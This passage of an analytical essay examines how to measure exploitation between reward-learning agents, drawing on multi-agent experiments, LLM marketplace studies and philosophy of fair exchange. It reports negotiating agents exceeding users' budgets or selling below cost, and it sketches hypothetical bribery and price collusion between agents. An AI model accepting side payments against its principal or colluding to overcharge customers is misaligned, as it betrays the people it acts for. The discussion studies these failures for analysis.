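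The verdict under any of these baselines also depends on the period it covers, as with the worker whose pay stopped halfway through. Suppose an agent pulls the lever in 1,000 episodes. For the first 600, it receives 2 each time and nets +1. Then the payments stop, and it nets −1 in each of the remaining 400. Compared with staying put, it is 600 − 400 = 200 ahead over the whole run, so it is not worse off overall. Judged episode by episode, it is worse off in each of the last 400.

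The total depends on when the experimenter stops. It is +600 when the payments end, falls to 0 after 1,200 episodes, and keeps falling for as long as the agent pulls the lever. But if the agent discounted later episodes, valuing each at 0.99 of the one before, the 600 paid episodes would be worth about 99.8. An endless run of unpaid episodes would then subtract only about 0.24, so the total would stay positive however long the agent worked unpaid.

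Whether the agent did well to accept the payments depends on the whole run. But it should decide whether to pull the lever tomorrow based only on what is still to come, because it keeps its earlier gains whatever it does. Those gains would excuse the giver's later conduct if they had been an advance for later work, but LIO agents make no such arrangement.

The baseline changes during training as well. An independent learner also loses reward while it explores, so in an episode-by-episode comparison the recipient has a low baseline to meet at first and a higher one later, even if the payments stay the same.

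### Measuring the alternative

After choosing a baseline, researchers still have to find out what the agent would have earned under it. Richens and colleagues note that they can measure this directly in a simulation, because they know all the random factors and can replay the same situation with one thing changed. This works well for one episode but less well for a whole training run. Once the agents' policies differ between runs, the same random numbers lead to different moves, so two runs that start from the same random seed soon have different chance events.

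Variation between runs can look like exploitation. Suppose payments have no effect, and an agent ends at 0 in half of all runs and at −1 in the other half, with or without them. If a researcher matches each run that has payments to an unrelated run that doesn't, a quarter of the pairs will show 0 without payments and −1 with them. Another quarter will show the reverse, but the formula counts gains as zero, so these pairs do not offset the losses. The formula therefore gives an average exploitation of 0.25.

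Averaging the returns before comparing them avoids this error but can hide real losses. Suppose an agent always earns 0 alone, but with payments earns 2 in half the runs and −1 in the other half. It gains 0.5 on average, so it counts as better off, although it loses in half the runs. Richens and colleagues give a medical example with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. With either treatment, 80% of patients recover. The first treatment never makes anyone worse off, but a tenth of those who receive the second die from it when they would have recovered untreated.

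Some games also have several stable outcomes. If two independent learners always end up with payoffs of 3 and 1, and chance decides which gets the 3, an agent that earns 2 with payments earns 1 less than it would in some runs without payments and 1 more than in others. Roles can also shift within a run. Chelărescu reports that the two agents in Cleanup oscillated in how they divided the work, so comparing "agent 1" across runs may mean comparing a cleaner with a harvester.

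The return test uses a baseline run in which nobody pays anyone, and removing all payments changes what every agent learns. A recipient deciding whether to refuse needs to know what would happen if it alone refused. In Cleanup, a harvester that has always paid for cleaning may never have learned to clean. If its partner refused the payments, the partner would have to keep the water clear by itself while the harvester kept taking apples. If the partner earns 4 with payments and would have earned 5 had both agents trained without them, it fails the return test, but it could earn even less than 4 by refusing.

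## Does an agent's return measure anyone's real interest?

Even once a baseline is chosen, an agent's return may be the wrong quantity to compare with it. In the modified Escape Room, leaving through the door is worth 1.1. Suppose the door agent pays the lever agent 1.5, the lever agent pulls the lever, and the door agent leaves, ending the episode. Each would have had 0 by staying put. Who loses from this deal depends on which payments are counted.

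| What counts | Lever agent | Door agent | Who ends below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental reward only | −1 | 1.1 | Lever agent, by 1 |
| Payments received, but not payments sent | 0.5 | 1.1 | Nobody |
| Payments received and sent | 0.5 | −0.4 | Door agent, by 0.4 |

### Who pays for a payment?

Chelărescu counts payments in both directions, so the door agent loses. A LIO policy's return includes the payments its agent receives but not those the agent sends, because the charge for giving falls only on the incentive function. Yang and colleagues argue that the policy doesn't determine the payments, so penalizing it would correct the wrong part of the agent. When they gave ordinary learners a "give reward" action, the policy did determine the payments, and they charged it the full amount.

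This makes sense for training an agent, but it means that no part of a LIO agent has to learn from its net return. The incentive function's training does include a charge for the payments the agent makes, but that charge has almost no weight in Cleanup. In the Escape Room, Yang and colleagues gave the charge full weight but applied it with a learning rate a tenth of the one they used for the giver's own reward.

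Lupu and Precup compared three rules for giving reward to other agents in the apple-gathering game Harvest. In the zero-sum version, the giver loses as much reward as the recipient gains. In the fixed-budget version, each agent starts an episode with 40 units that it can only give away. In the third version, an agent gains one unit to give away for every two apples it collects. Giving from a budget doesn't reduce the giver's own reward, so these gifts add to the total reward. With a budget like this in the Escape Room, the two agents would end with a total reward of 1.6, although the game itself yields only 0.1.

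Early in training, the zero-sum agents gave away more than they gathered, partly because exploration made them give at random. Their returns were negative for part of each episode, even though the game itself never gives negative rewards. If they had given from a budget, the same gifts would not have lowered their returns.

How to count a payment depends on whether the giver gives up something it could have used. A firm that pays a supplier has less money afterwards. In LIO, a payment is a number that enters another agent's training, and the giver has nothing else to spend it on. This casts doubt on the harvester's return of −60 in Cleanup, which is a real loss only if someone has to cover the payments, because neither the harvester's policy nor its incentive function was learning from a figure anywhere near that low.

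### Good pay for a neglected task

A LIO recipient's training does not distinguish payments from environmental reward, so the payments change what it learns to pursue. It can collect a high total reward while neglecting the task its designer intended.

In Cleanup, total return and apples collected give opposite results. The cleaner came out far ahead by total return, but it collected hardly any apples, so if its designer wanted apples, it did worse than it would have done alone. The harvester lost about 65 in total return but gained about 35 in apples.

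Environmental return ignores wages, so by this measure even a payment of 9 would leave the lever agent exploited. Total return counts wages, but it treats any payment as a full substitute for the task. Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 for each parcel and normally delivers ten. Another robot pays it 12 to stay in the depot and keep the road clear. The delivery robot's total return rises from 10 to 12, so it passes the return test, but its owner has ten undelivered parcels and no use for the robot's reward.

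Lupu and Precup saw this kind of risk in their budget schemes, where large enough gifts could draw agents away from the environment's rewards. Yang and colleagues suggested connecting their work to research on reward tampering, which is interference with the process that produces an agent's reward. Whether such interference also wrongs the recipient, for example by deceiving it, is a separate question.

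One way to combine the measures is to let *k* be the amount one unit of payment can buy of what the task was meant to provide. A payment of *x* then leaves the lever agent with *kx* − 1. If *k* is 1, this is the total return, and the agent breaks even with a payment of 1. If *k* is 0.5, the payment has to reach 2, which is the most that LIO can pay in this game. If *k* is 0, no payment is enough. *k* depends on what the payment can be used for outside the game. It may be close to 1 for money that goes to the robot's owner, and it is 0 for a payment that is only a training signal.

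### Equal numbers and unequal benefits

Designers also choose the scale of each agent's rewards. Multiplying all of an agent's rewards by ten doesn't change its best policy, so an ideal learner would behave as before. Real learners may behave differently, as Altmann and colleagues found when they rescaled the payoffs for LIO. If there are no payments, rescaling doesn't change the return test's verdict. Both returns it compares grow tenfold, which enlarges any existing shortfall but can't create or remove one.

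Payments between agents change this. A payment of 1.5 more than covers the lever agent's penalty of 1. If the lever agent's designer had made all its environmental rewards ten times larger, the penalty would be 10, and the same payment would leave the agent with a net return of −8.5. No payment that LIO allows would cover that penalty. The agent would have the same preferences over everything in the game except payments, yet the verdict would change from no exploitation to a great deal of it.

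Comparisons between two agents are even more sensitive. In the original Escape Room, a payment of 5.5 leaves both agents with 4.5. If the door agent's designer had valued the exit at 100 instead of 10, and scaled the agent's penalties in proportion, equal returns would require a payment of 50.5. A reward function determines how an agent trades off its own outcomes, but not how its gains compare with another agent's. Economists face the same problem when they compare different people's utilities. Lupu and Precup point out that their zero-sum scheme assumes the giver and the recipient value a gift equally.

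A simulated market built at Microsoft illustrates the choice of scale. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) used it in *Magentic Marketplace* to study agents that run on large language models. Some agents order meals for customers, and others sell for restaurants. A customer's gain is the value of a suitable meal minus its price. Bansal and colleagues set that value at twice the average price of the dishes the customer wants, so that the customer's gain equals the restaurant's revenue when the meal sells at the average price. If that price is $10, each side gets 10. With a factor of three, the customer would get 20 at the same price. The even split therefore comes from the designers' choice of factor, and it leaves out what the meal costs the restaurant to make.

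### Losses to the people behind the agents

The customers in this market are the agents' principals, the people or firms that the agents act for. They bear the cost when an agent chooses badly. If a meal lacks a dish or amenity the customer asked for, the customer gets no value from it but still pays for it.

Bansal and colleagues found that the agents bought much too quickly. They picked the first offer they received in 60% to 100% of cases and almost never picked the third, so a restaurant gained more from answering fast than from better food or lower prices. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues attribute the losses to mistakes, since the agents had no incentive to work against their customers.

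A principal can also lose because the other side's agent negotiates better. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also knew its user's budget, and the seller's agent also had an estimate of the wholesale cost.

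Zhu and colleagues measured how much money users lose when a weaker agent negotiates for them. Their baseline was negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models. They then replaced one copy with a weaker model and compared the 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed. Buyers with weaker agents paid 1% to 2% more, and sellers with weaker agents received 7% to 14% less. The sellers' figure is the fall in the sale price, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as a loss of earnings. Since the sellers' costs stay the same, their profits must have fallen by a larger percentage.

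Some agents also broke their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, went over the buyer's budget at a rate of 11.8% and sold below cost at a rate of 7.9%, compared with 1.7% and 0.5% for DeepSeek-R1. Several models paid more than the retail price when the budget was generous, often after the seller's agent had asked how much they could spend.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found a similar gap between models in a market for real goods. In December 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave 69 of its employees $100 each and had Claude agents trade their belongings for them. The agents worked from a short interview with each employee and did not consult anyone while trading. Four versions of the market ran in parallel. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model,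 instead of Opus. Only one version was real, and its agents struck 186 deals worth a little over $4,000.

For the same item, sellers earned $2.68 more on average with Opus than with Haiku, and buyers paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12, so these differences are substantial. In one case, a broken bicycle went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and for $38 when Haiku was. Anthropic cautions that the averages may overstate Opus's bargaining advantage if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

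The participants did not seem to notice. They saw their results from all four markets without knowing which model had acted for them, and they rated Opus and Haiku deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a difference that could easily be chance. Perhaps a few dollars mattered less to them than whether they wanted the item. One participant's agent bought him exactly the snowboard he already owned, a problem that comparing prices would not reveal.

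These losses are of different kinds. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, compares what agents achieve with what ideal bargainers would achieve in equilibrium. The comparison shows whether an agent creates value, transfers it to the other side or destroys it. The $27 difference on the bicycle was a transfer, because the buyer gained what the seller lost. A meal that meets none of a customer's needs destroys value. Only the transfer could be exploitation, although the principal is worse off in both cases.

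In all three marketplace studies, the money at stake did not belong to the agent, so the natural measure is what happened to the principal. The return test can be adapted by comparing the principal's position with what it would have been under some baseline. The agent's own return could serve as the measure only if it rose and fell with the principal's interests, and payments from other agents can prevent that.

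### Deals at someone else's expense

Bribery is the clearest case. Suppose a buying agent could get a part for $100, but a seller's agent offers it a private payment to accept a price of $120. The buying agent's reward is *k* points for each dollar it saves its firm, and each point of the bribe costs the seller a dollar. The buying agent gains if the bribe is more than 20*k* points, and the seller gains if it is less than 20 points. No bribe benefits both if *k* is 1, but any bribe between 2 and 20 points does if *k* is 0.1. In that second case, a bribe of 5 points leaves the buying agent 3 points ahead and the seller $15 ahead, so both agents pass the return test even though the firm has overpaid by $20.

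The size of bribe an agent requires therefore depends on the scale of its rewards. If all of the buying agent's rewards were divided by ten, an ideal learner would shop the same way when nobody is paying it, but a bribe one-tenth the size would be enough to sway it.

Payments can also harm people who have no agent in the deal. Suppose two sellers can each supply a product at a cost of $10, and competition keeps the price just above that. One pays the other $4 to stay out of the market and then charges $19. The active seller keeps $5, the idle one has $4, and both are better off. The customer pays almost $9 more. Bansal and colleagues note that earlier experiments with pairs of agents had already shown collusion.

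For the sellers, price competition is a social dilemma, because each gains by undercutting the other but both do worse when both undercut. Yang and colleagues' proof that two LIO agents learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma would apply equally if the players were sellers and cooperating meant keeping prices high. High combined returns indicate a good outcome only if the players are the only ones affected. Neither seller exploits the other here, so the objection to their deal has to take into account how the customer fares.

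### Could the agent itself lose?

People disagree about whether an AI agent has interests. On one view, a reward is just a number that one program uses to adjust another, so nothing feels the lever agent's loss of 1, and the loss matters only if it matters to a person. On another view, having interests means having goals that can succeed or fail, so a system that pursues goals might have interests, especially if it is much more sophisticated than the agents in the Escape Room. Others reply that pursuing goals is not enough because welfare requires conscious experience. There is no agreed test for whether an AI system has experiences.

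An agent's behaviour alone does not show whether it has interests of its own. In Project Deal, one participant told her agent to buy something for itself, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls. The agent may have been expressing a preference or just following an instruction. Another agent in the same market mentioned moving into a new home, and Anthropic suspects that it was playing the part of a human online.

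Even if agents have interests, their returns may not measure them. If return were welfare, a designer could double an agent's welfare by doubling every reward, without changing its behavior. Someone who believes that the lever agent can be wronged for its own sake still has to explain what is good or bad for it.

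## Can a deal that benefits both sides still be exploitative?

If the door agent in the original Escape Room pays the lever agent 1.1 to pull the lever, the lever agent ends up only 0.1 better off than if it had stayed put. The deal therefore passes the return test when staying put is the baseline. Anyone who still objects must argue that the lever agent was entitled to a gain of more than 0.1.

Many philosophers would allow that kind of objection, because a person can take unfair advantage of someone who still gains from the deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes harmful exploitation, such as slavery, which leaves the victim worse off, from mutually beneficial exploitation, which leaves both sides better off but gives one of them less than is fair. The return test detects only losses, so it can detect the harmful exploitation of a lever agent that keeps pulling after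 its pay has stopped, but not mutually beneficial exploitation.

Exploitation can also be transactional, when a particular deal is unfair, or structural, when the rules are unfair. A factory that underpays its workers exploits them transactionally, while Marx thought that capitalism as a whole was exploitative. Yang and colleagues capped LIO payments, which kept the lever agent's share small however much its partner would otherwise have paid. If that was unfair, the unfairness was structural, although the door agents profited from the cap and the experimenters who set it did not.

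The standard example of mutually beneficial exploitation is a hiker lost in the desert who meets someone selling a bottle of water for $1,000. The hiker would rather pay than die, and the seller would rather have the money than the water, so both gain. Yet the seller seems to take unfair advantage of the hiker's thirst. The hiker loses only compared with a fair deal. If $5 was a fair price, the hiker ends up $995 worse off than they should have been.

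*Who is Wronged by Wrongful Exploitation* (2016) treats voluntary deals that benefit both sides as the most challenging cases. Harmful deals are easier to condemn because the harm, or the fraud or force behind it, explains what is wrong with them.

### What would a competitive market charge?

The seller took only a small share of the gain. Suppose the hiker values survival at $1 million and the water is worth almost nothing to the seller. The sale then creates a surplus of about $1 million, of which the seller gets $1,000, or 0.1%. If exploiting someone meant taking most of the surplus, the hiker would be exploiting the seller.

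A much older approach is to compare the price with what other people pay. In 1661, John Locke argued that the just price of a good is the market price in the place where it is sold. A merchant could charge more for corn in Dunkirk during a famine than in Ostend, which had no famine. But if anchors usually sold for £100, charging the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 would be unjust. The hiker is in the captain's position, since the seller's price reflects one person's desperation and not a general shortage.

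Actual market prices can be unfair too, so in 1996 the philosopher Alan Wertheimer proposed using a hypothetical market price as the standard. He defined a fair price as what the good would sell for in a competitive market where neither side had an information advantage or was under undue pressure. He accepted that this price might not be just, all things considered, but thought it might well be non-exploitative.

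The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises objections to both conditions. Universities charge students for knowledge that the students lack, so profiting from an information gap is not always unfair, although deceiving someone is. Pressure is not always unfair either. Someone who forgot their lunch will pay more for a sandwich, but a seller who charges the usual price does them no wrong. Demanding $100,000 to save a drowning person, however, is unfair. The difference depends on how severe the pressure is and where it came from, and judging that may require a prior theory of justice, in which case people who disagree about justice would also disagree about the fair price.

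A competitive market could itself be exploitative if desperate people bid down each other's wages. An older economic definition counts workers as exploited if they earn less than the value their work adds, which rules out exploitation in perfectly competitive markets. The encyclopedia objects that a definition should not settle such a moral question, and the same objection applies to Wertheimer's standard.

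For learning agents, there is a further difficulty. Water has an ordinary price outside the desert, but nobody trades pulls of a lever outside the Escape Room, so a researcher would have to invent the market. Suppose agents have fixed roles and each door agent needs one lever agent. The competitive price then depends on how many of each there are:

| Imagined market | Competitive payment |
|---|---|
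| Three lever agents, two door agents | About 1, since the idle lever agent undercuts the others |
| Two lever agents, three door agents | About 10, since the door agents outbid one another |
| Two of each | Anything from 1 to 10 |
| Equal numbers, but agents can switch roles | 5.5, since at any other payment everyone prefers the same role |

All four markets can be free of ignorance and undue pressure. The payment of 1.1 looks normal in the first market and exploitative in the last, and the game doesn't specify which market to imagine.

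### Does the payment meet the recipient's needs?

Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder judge a deal by whether the weaker party gains enough to meet their basic needs. In their view, people have a value that others should respect by helping when those needs go unmet, and an exploiter treats the unmet needs as a chance for profit. This view fits the example of a factory that pays less than its workers need to live on, and it explains why exploiting the poor seems worse than exploiting the rich.

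The standard is less convincing as a general test of fairness. Two very poor people can trade fairly even if neither can meet the other's needs, and a rich person can cheat another rich person over the price of a yacht even if both have all they need. The standard is also hard to apply to small purchases. Someone who buys an apple from a poor stallholder surely does not have to cover the stallholder's needs for a year, or even for a day if there are many other customers.

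A duty to offer better terms to anyone in need may also encourage recklessness, because people can gamble knowing that others will bear part of the loss. Defenders of the duty could exclude needs that people bring on themselves, but they would then have to say how much a seller may charge people who caused their own trouble.

The agents in the Escape Room have no basic needs, so the standard could apply only to people whose income depends on an agent. The cleaner in Cleanup does resemble a worker with a single employer, because it depends on the harvester's payments. But in Chelărescu's experiment the harvester lost, so dependence does not always lead to low pay.

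Malmqvist and Szigeti (2025) use a desert café to show that dependence is not enough for exploitation. The café sells water to thirsty hikers at about the price other customers pay, far below what the hikers would accept. The hikers are vulnerable and the café profits from them, but it does not seem to exploit them. Malmqvist and Szigeti find it attractive to combine vulnerability with a limit on the gain, as in the philosopher Mikhail Valdman's definition of exploitation as extracting excessive benefit from someone vulnerable. This definition gives the right answer for the café and for the $1,000 bottle, but it requires a standard for what counts as excessive.

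### The non-worseness claim

Even if the terms of a deal are unfair, it may not be wrong to offer them. Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, describes an employer who offers a job that pays too little to live on, although the business could pay more and still make a profit. The worker has no better option, and would have none if the business did not exist, so the worker accepts. The employer can defend the wage with an argument that Wertheimer formulated but did not accept:

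1. The employer has a right not to hire the worker at all.
2. The job leaves both of them better off, the worker consents to it, and it harms nobody else.
3. A deal like this cannot be morally worse than no deal.
4. An act that is no worse than something the employer has a right to do cannot be seriously wrong.
5. So hiring the worker at the unfair wage cannot be seriously wrong.

Step 3 is called the non-worseness claim. In the Escape Room, the corresponding argument is that a door agent may leave its partner alone, which gives the partner 0, so paying the partner 1.1 and leaving it with 0.1 cannot be worse.

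The philosopher Matt Zwolinski defends this reasoning in *The Ethics of Price Gouging* (2008), where he argues that it is permissible for sellers to raise their prices in an emergency. Few people blame those who stay at home after a disaster, yet someone who brings generators to sell at inflated prices does more for the victims. Zwolinski also thinks it would be unfair to impose an extra duty on such a seller, who is already doing more than morality requires. In *Price Gouging, Non-Worseness, and Distributive Justice* (2009), he clarifies that the argument is about what sellers may do and doesn't need to show that they are good people.

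One can also accept the non-worseness claim and conclude instead that walking away is worse than it seems. This is persuasive in the desert case, because a seller who walked away would be leaving the hiker to die, and few people think anyone has a right to do that. The claim therefore doesn't justify the $1,000 price. It is a better defence of low wages, because a firm usually has no duty to hire any particular person.

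### Why a beneficial deal might still be wrong

Suppose the sea is so rough that a person on the shore has no duty to attempt a rescue. They row out anyway and reach two swimmers. They could pull both aboard with no extra risk, but they save one and leave the other to drown. Saving one is better than staying ashore, but many people would say that saving only one is wrong, even though staying ashore would have been permissible. If they are right, step 4 of the employer's argument is false, because an act can be better than a permissible one and still be impermissible.

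In *The Nonworseness Claim and the Moral Permissibility of Better-Than-Permissible Acts*, Bailey (2011) argues for the same conclusion about deals such as sweatshop contracts, which leave workers better off than if the firm had stayed out of their country, as it was permitted to do. He holds that both consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, and their opponents have reason to reject the non-worseness claim.

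Faraci traces its appeal to several confusions. "Morally worse" can mean that the result is less good or that the act is more wrong, and how good the result is does not settle how wrong the act is. The employer also has an option that outsiders may lack. A government that can only permit or prevent the job may have to choose between an unfair wage and no wage, but the employer could pay more. Finally, pointing out that the worker benefits does not answer a complaint about fairness, unless only welfare and consent matter. Faraci compares that reply to excusing a forced deal because everyone profits from it, which would ignore the complaint about force.

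*The Value of Fairness and the Wrong of Wage Exploitation* (2020) points out that to defeat the employer's argument, fairness must give employers more than some moral reason against the deal. That reason can be too weak to make the deal wrong, especially when the deal lifts someone out of poverty. Some critics therefore add that an employer who profits from unjust conditions becomes complicit in the injustice. This strengthens the case against many real sweatshops, but it doesn't apply when nobody caused the vulnerability.

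The dispute is sometimes called the paradox of exploitation. Ferguson (2024), in *Exploitation’s grounding problem*, summarises an argument that unfair employment can be wrong only if it is also wrong to leave the worker without the job. Four claims, each plausible on its own, lead to this difficulty:

- A consensual deal that benefits both sides is morally better than no deal.
- Unfair deals are impermissible.
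- Anything morally better than a permissible act is itself permissible.
- People are usually free not to make a deal.

If people are free not to deal, and an unfair deal is better than no deal, then the unfair deal must be permissible, which contradicts the second claim. At least one of the four claims must therefore be false. The swimmers are a reason to reject the third. Another solution is to weaken the first, so that at least one beneficial deal, but not necessarily every one, has to be better than no deal. In the Escape Room, a payment of 5.5 might then be better than no deal, while a payment of 1.1 is worse. This makes the four claims consistent, but it means accepting that it would be better for a poor worker to have no job than an unfair one that the worker wants.

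In a 2016 paper, Ferguson defends the principle that permissible acts are better than impermissible ones, arguing that a rule should not forbid what it exists to promote. Faraci replies that this assumes morality is only about producing good results. If treating people fairly matters in its own right, an agent may have to do so even when the results are worse.

Faraci also defends what he calls the Reasonable View, on which the employer wrongs the worker but outsiders should not do anything that would lead the employer to withdraw the job. Prohibiting an unfair deal can deprive the weaker party of their best option. But if a seller has a monopoly, a price limit may lead to a better deal rather than no deal. A rescuer who is forbidden to charge a fortune might still perform the rescue for a reasonable fee. Similarly, the door agent would still gain 7 if the designers set a minimum payment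 of 3. In a competitive market, the buyer may gain too little to cover a minimum payment, so setting one could end the deal.

### Does consent make an unfair deal acceptable?

Ferguson has more recently argued that valid consent can override unfairness, even without the non-worseness claim. His example is a smartwatch he could have sold online for $75, which he assumes was a fair price. He thought of offering it to a neighbour for $20, then gave it to her for nothing. He was free to do any of these things. If people may give away their property or labour, or sell it at a fair price, Ferguson sees no reason why they may not accept an unfair price in between. People can even consent to deals that tend to harm them, such as buying cigarettes or lottery tickets.

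An obvious objection is that someone who sells a watch cheaply as a favour does not want a higher price, whereas an underpaid worker does. Ferguson replies that if this difference mattered, an employer might wrong one worker but not another on identical terms, because of attitudes the employer could not detect. This reply is weak for wages, since most employers can safely assume that their workers would accept higher pay.

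Ferguson also asks whether people might have an unwaivable right to a fair deal. On one theory, having a right includes the power to waive it, so there can be no such right. On another, rights protect people's interests, and a minimum-wage law might give workers a right they cannot waive. But an unfair job serves a worker's interests better than no job, so he argues that if those interests are strong enough to create a right to fair terms, they should also create a right to be offered a deal, which few people believe exists.

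If he is right, exploitation that benefits both sides is wrong only when something invalidates the consent. Fraud, coercion, and pressure that prevents a person from thinking clearly all do this. Ferguson understands coercion as getting someone to act by threatening to do something impermissible. The hiker's consent is invalid if the seller has a duty to help, because leaving the hiker to die would then be impermissible. But a firm that is free not to hire makes no such threat when it offers a bad job. Ferguson concludes that many deals commonly called exploitative are not wrong.

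Neither this defence nor the non-worseness claim applies to LIO payments, because both require consent and recipients cannot refuse the payments. The contracts of Christoffersen and colleagues come closer to meeting that requirement because any agent can veto them, so both arguments bear directly on whether a proposer that keeps the whole surplus does anything wrong.

### Extortion in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

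One agent can also impose an unequal deal without paying the other anything. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) shows how to do this when two players meet repeatedly. In each round of the game, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Call the players X and Y. X looks only at the previous round and cooperates with a probability that depends on what happened in it. To claim three times as large a gain as Y, measured from the 1 that each would get under mutual defection, X can use these probabilities:

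| Previous round | X's gain above 1, minus three times Y's | X's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 3 × 2 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| X cooperated, Y defected | −1 − 3 × 4 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| X defected, Y cooperated | 4 − 3 × (−1) = 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 − 3 × 0 = 0 | 0 |

The middle column, divided by 26, is the expected change in X's cooperation from one round to the next, where cooperating counts as 1 and defecting as 0. Over a long game, these changes average out to zero, because X's rate of cooperation cannot rise or fall forever. The middle column must therefore average zero as well. So, with *s* standing for a player's average score,

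*s*ₓ − 1 = 3(*s*ᵧ − 1),

whatever Y does. Press and Dyson proved this by making a determinant, a quantity from matrix algebra, equal to zero, and they called such strategies zero-determinant strategies. They call a strategy extortionate if it claims a multiple greater than 1, and the multiple is the extortion factor.

Whenever Y raises its score above 1, X's score rises above 1 by three times as much. Y does best by always cooperating. X then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 on average and defects in the other 4, so Y averages 3 × 7/11, or about 1.91, and X averages about 3.73.

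| How often Y cooperates | Y's average score | X's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 |
| Half the time, at random | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always | 1.91 | 3.73 |

If independent learners would have settled into mutual defection, the deal passes the return test. Y gets 1.91 instead of 1, and no other strategy would do better against X's fixed one. But Y cooperates in every round and gets much less than the 3 it would have had if X had done the same.

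X cannot increase the factor without limit. With a factor of 5, a fully cooperating Y gets about 1.59 and X gets about 3.94. As the factor grows, X's score approaches 4.33 and Y's approaches 1, where Y would have no reason to cooperate. With a factor of 1, both players get 3. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, is a strategy with a factor of 1.

A learner can comply with X's extortion without knowing about it. Press and Dyson simulated a Y that kept making small changes to its strategy to raise its own score against an X with an extortion factor of 5. In every run, Y ended up giving X the highest score X's strategy allowed. They did not prove that this always happens. A player that understands the situation can refuse to cooperate, which lowers both scores, in the hope that X will lower the factor, but refusing achieves nothing if X's strategy is fixed.

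As with the low wage, whether X does anything wrong depends on whether X may defect or owes Y cooperation. If X has a right to defect in every round, both players would get 1 without X's scheme, and the non-worseness claim favours X. If X owes Y cooperation, X's strategy threatens Y with something impermissible, which makes it coercive by Ferguson's definition. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so they cannot determine which case applies.

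People comply with such strategies too. In experiments reported in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), volunteers played against computer programs, some extortionate and others generous. When the games were long and the volunteers knew they were playing a computer, the extortionate programs scored higher than the generous ones. After a period of learning, the volunteers cooperated about equally often with both kinds, and more than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them.

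Extortion works less well when extortioners meet each other. If both players demand three times the other's gain, both demands can be met only if neither gains anything, so both get 1. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) argues that these strategies do not last in an evolving population. An extortioner could try to recognise other extortioners and treat them differently, but its opponents would evolve to counteract this. A partner's resistance can also matter if the extortioner can adapt. *Outlearning extortioners* (2023) finds that "unbending" strategies can foster fairness and cooperation.

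## What share of the gains is fair?

A critic who objects to a deal that leaves the weaker side better off has to say how much that side should have gained. The simplest answer is an equal share of the surplus, which is the total gain the deal creates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an employer who gains $10 an hour from a worker's labour and a worker who needs $2 an hour to subsist. Employing the worker creates a surplus of $8 an hour. At a wage of $3, the employer gets $7 of the surplus and the worker gets $1. An equal split would require a wage of $6.

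Economists and mathematicians have proposed more general rules. Most of them start from a disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they make no deal. Nearly all the rules lead to the same payment in the simplest version of the Escape Room, but they lead to different payments when something limits the payments, when more agents join, or when one agent can threaten another.

### Nash's bargaining rule

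In 1950, the mathematician John Nash listed conditions for a reasonable division and proved that only one rule meets them all. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, use these conditions to compare several rules:

- **Pareto optimality:** no other available outcome would make one party better off without making the other worse off.
- **Impartiality:** the result doesn't depend on which party is called first and which second.
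- **Invariance to affine transformations:** the result doesn't depend on the units or the zero point of either party's payoffs.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the choice between two outcomes doesn't depend on what else is available.

The rule is to choose the outcome with the largest value of

(*V*₁ − *d*₁) × (*V*₂ − *d*₂),

where *V* is what a party gets from the deal and *d* is what it gets without one.

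The proof is short if the parties can also agree to lotteries between outcomes. We can choose units so that each party gains 1 from the outcome with the largest product of gains. No available pair of gains can then add up to more than 2, because a lottery between that pair and the original outcome, with a small chance of the pair, would have a larger product. If every pair of gains adding up to 2 or less were available, the parties would be in identical positions, so impartiality and Pareto optimality would give each of them 1. Removing the options that aren't actually available doesn't change the choice.

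In the Escape Room with a door reward of 10, if both agents would otherwise stay put and get 0, the product of their gains for a payment of *x* is (*x* − 1)(10 − *x*). It is 8 at a payment of 2, 18 at a payment of 4, and peaks at 20.25 at a payment of 5.5, where each agent nets 4.5. That payment is far above the limit of 2 that Yang and colleagues set for LIO.

The rule also works well for the two independent learners that both ran to the closed door. If the disagreement point is −1 for each agent, the product becomes *x*(11 − *x*), which still has its maximum at 5.5, although the lowest payment that the return test allows falls from 1 to 0. The Nash payment here depends only on the difference between the two agents' disagreement points, so a failure that hurts both equally doesn't change it. If only the lever agent's alternative falls to −1, the payment drops to 5, because an agent gets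 half a unit less from the deal for each unit its own alternative falls.

### Where the rules come apart

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the most disputed of Nash's conditions. Suppose agents A and B can choose between payoffs of (0, 10), (7.5, 7.5) and (10, 0), or a lottery over them, and get nothing if they disagree. Nash's rule selects (7.5, 7.5). Then suppose B's payoff in the last option rises from 0 to 7. The payoffs (10, 7) have a product of 70, the highest available, so Nash's rule selects them. The improvement in one of B's possible payoffs has therefore reduced what B receives from 7.5 to 7.

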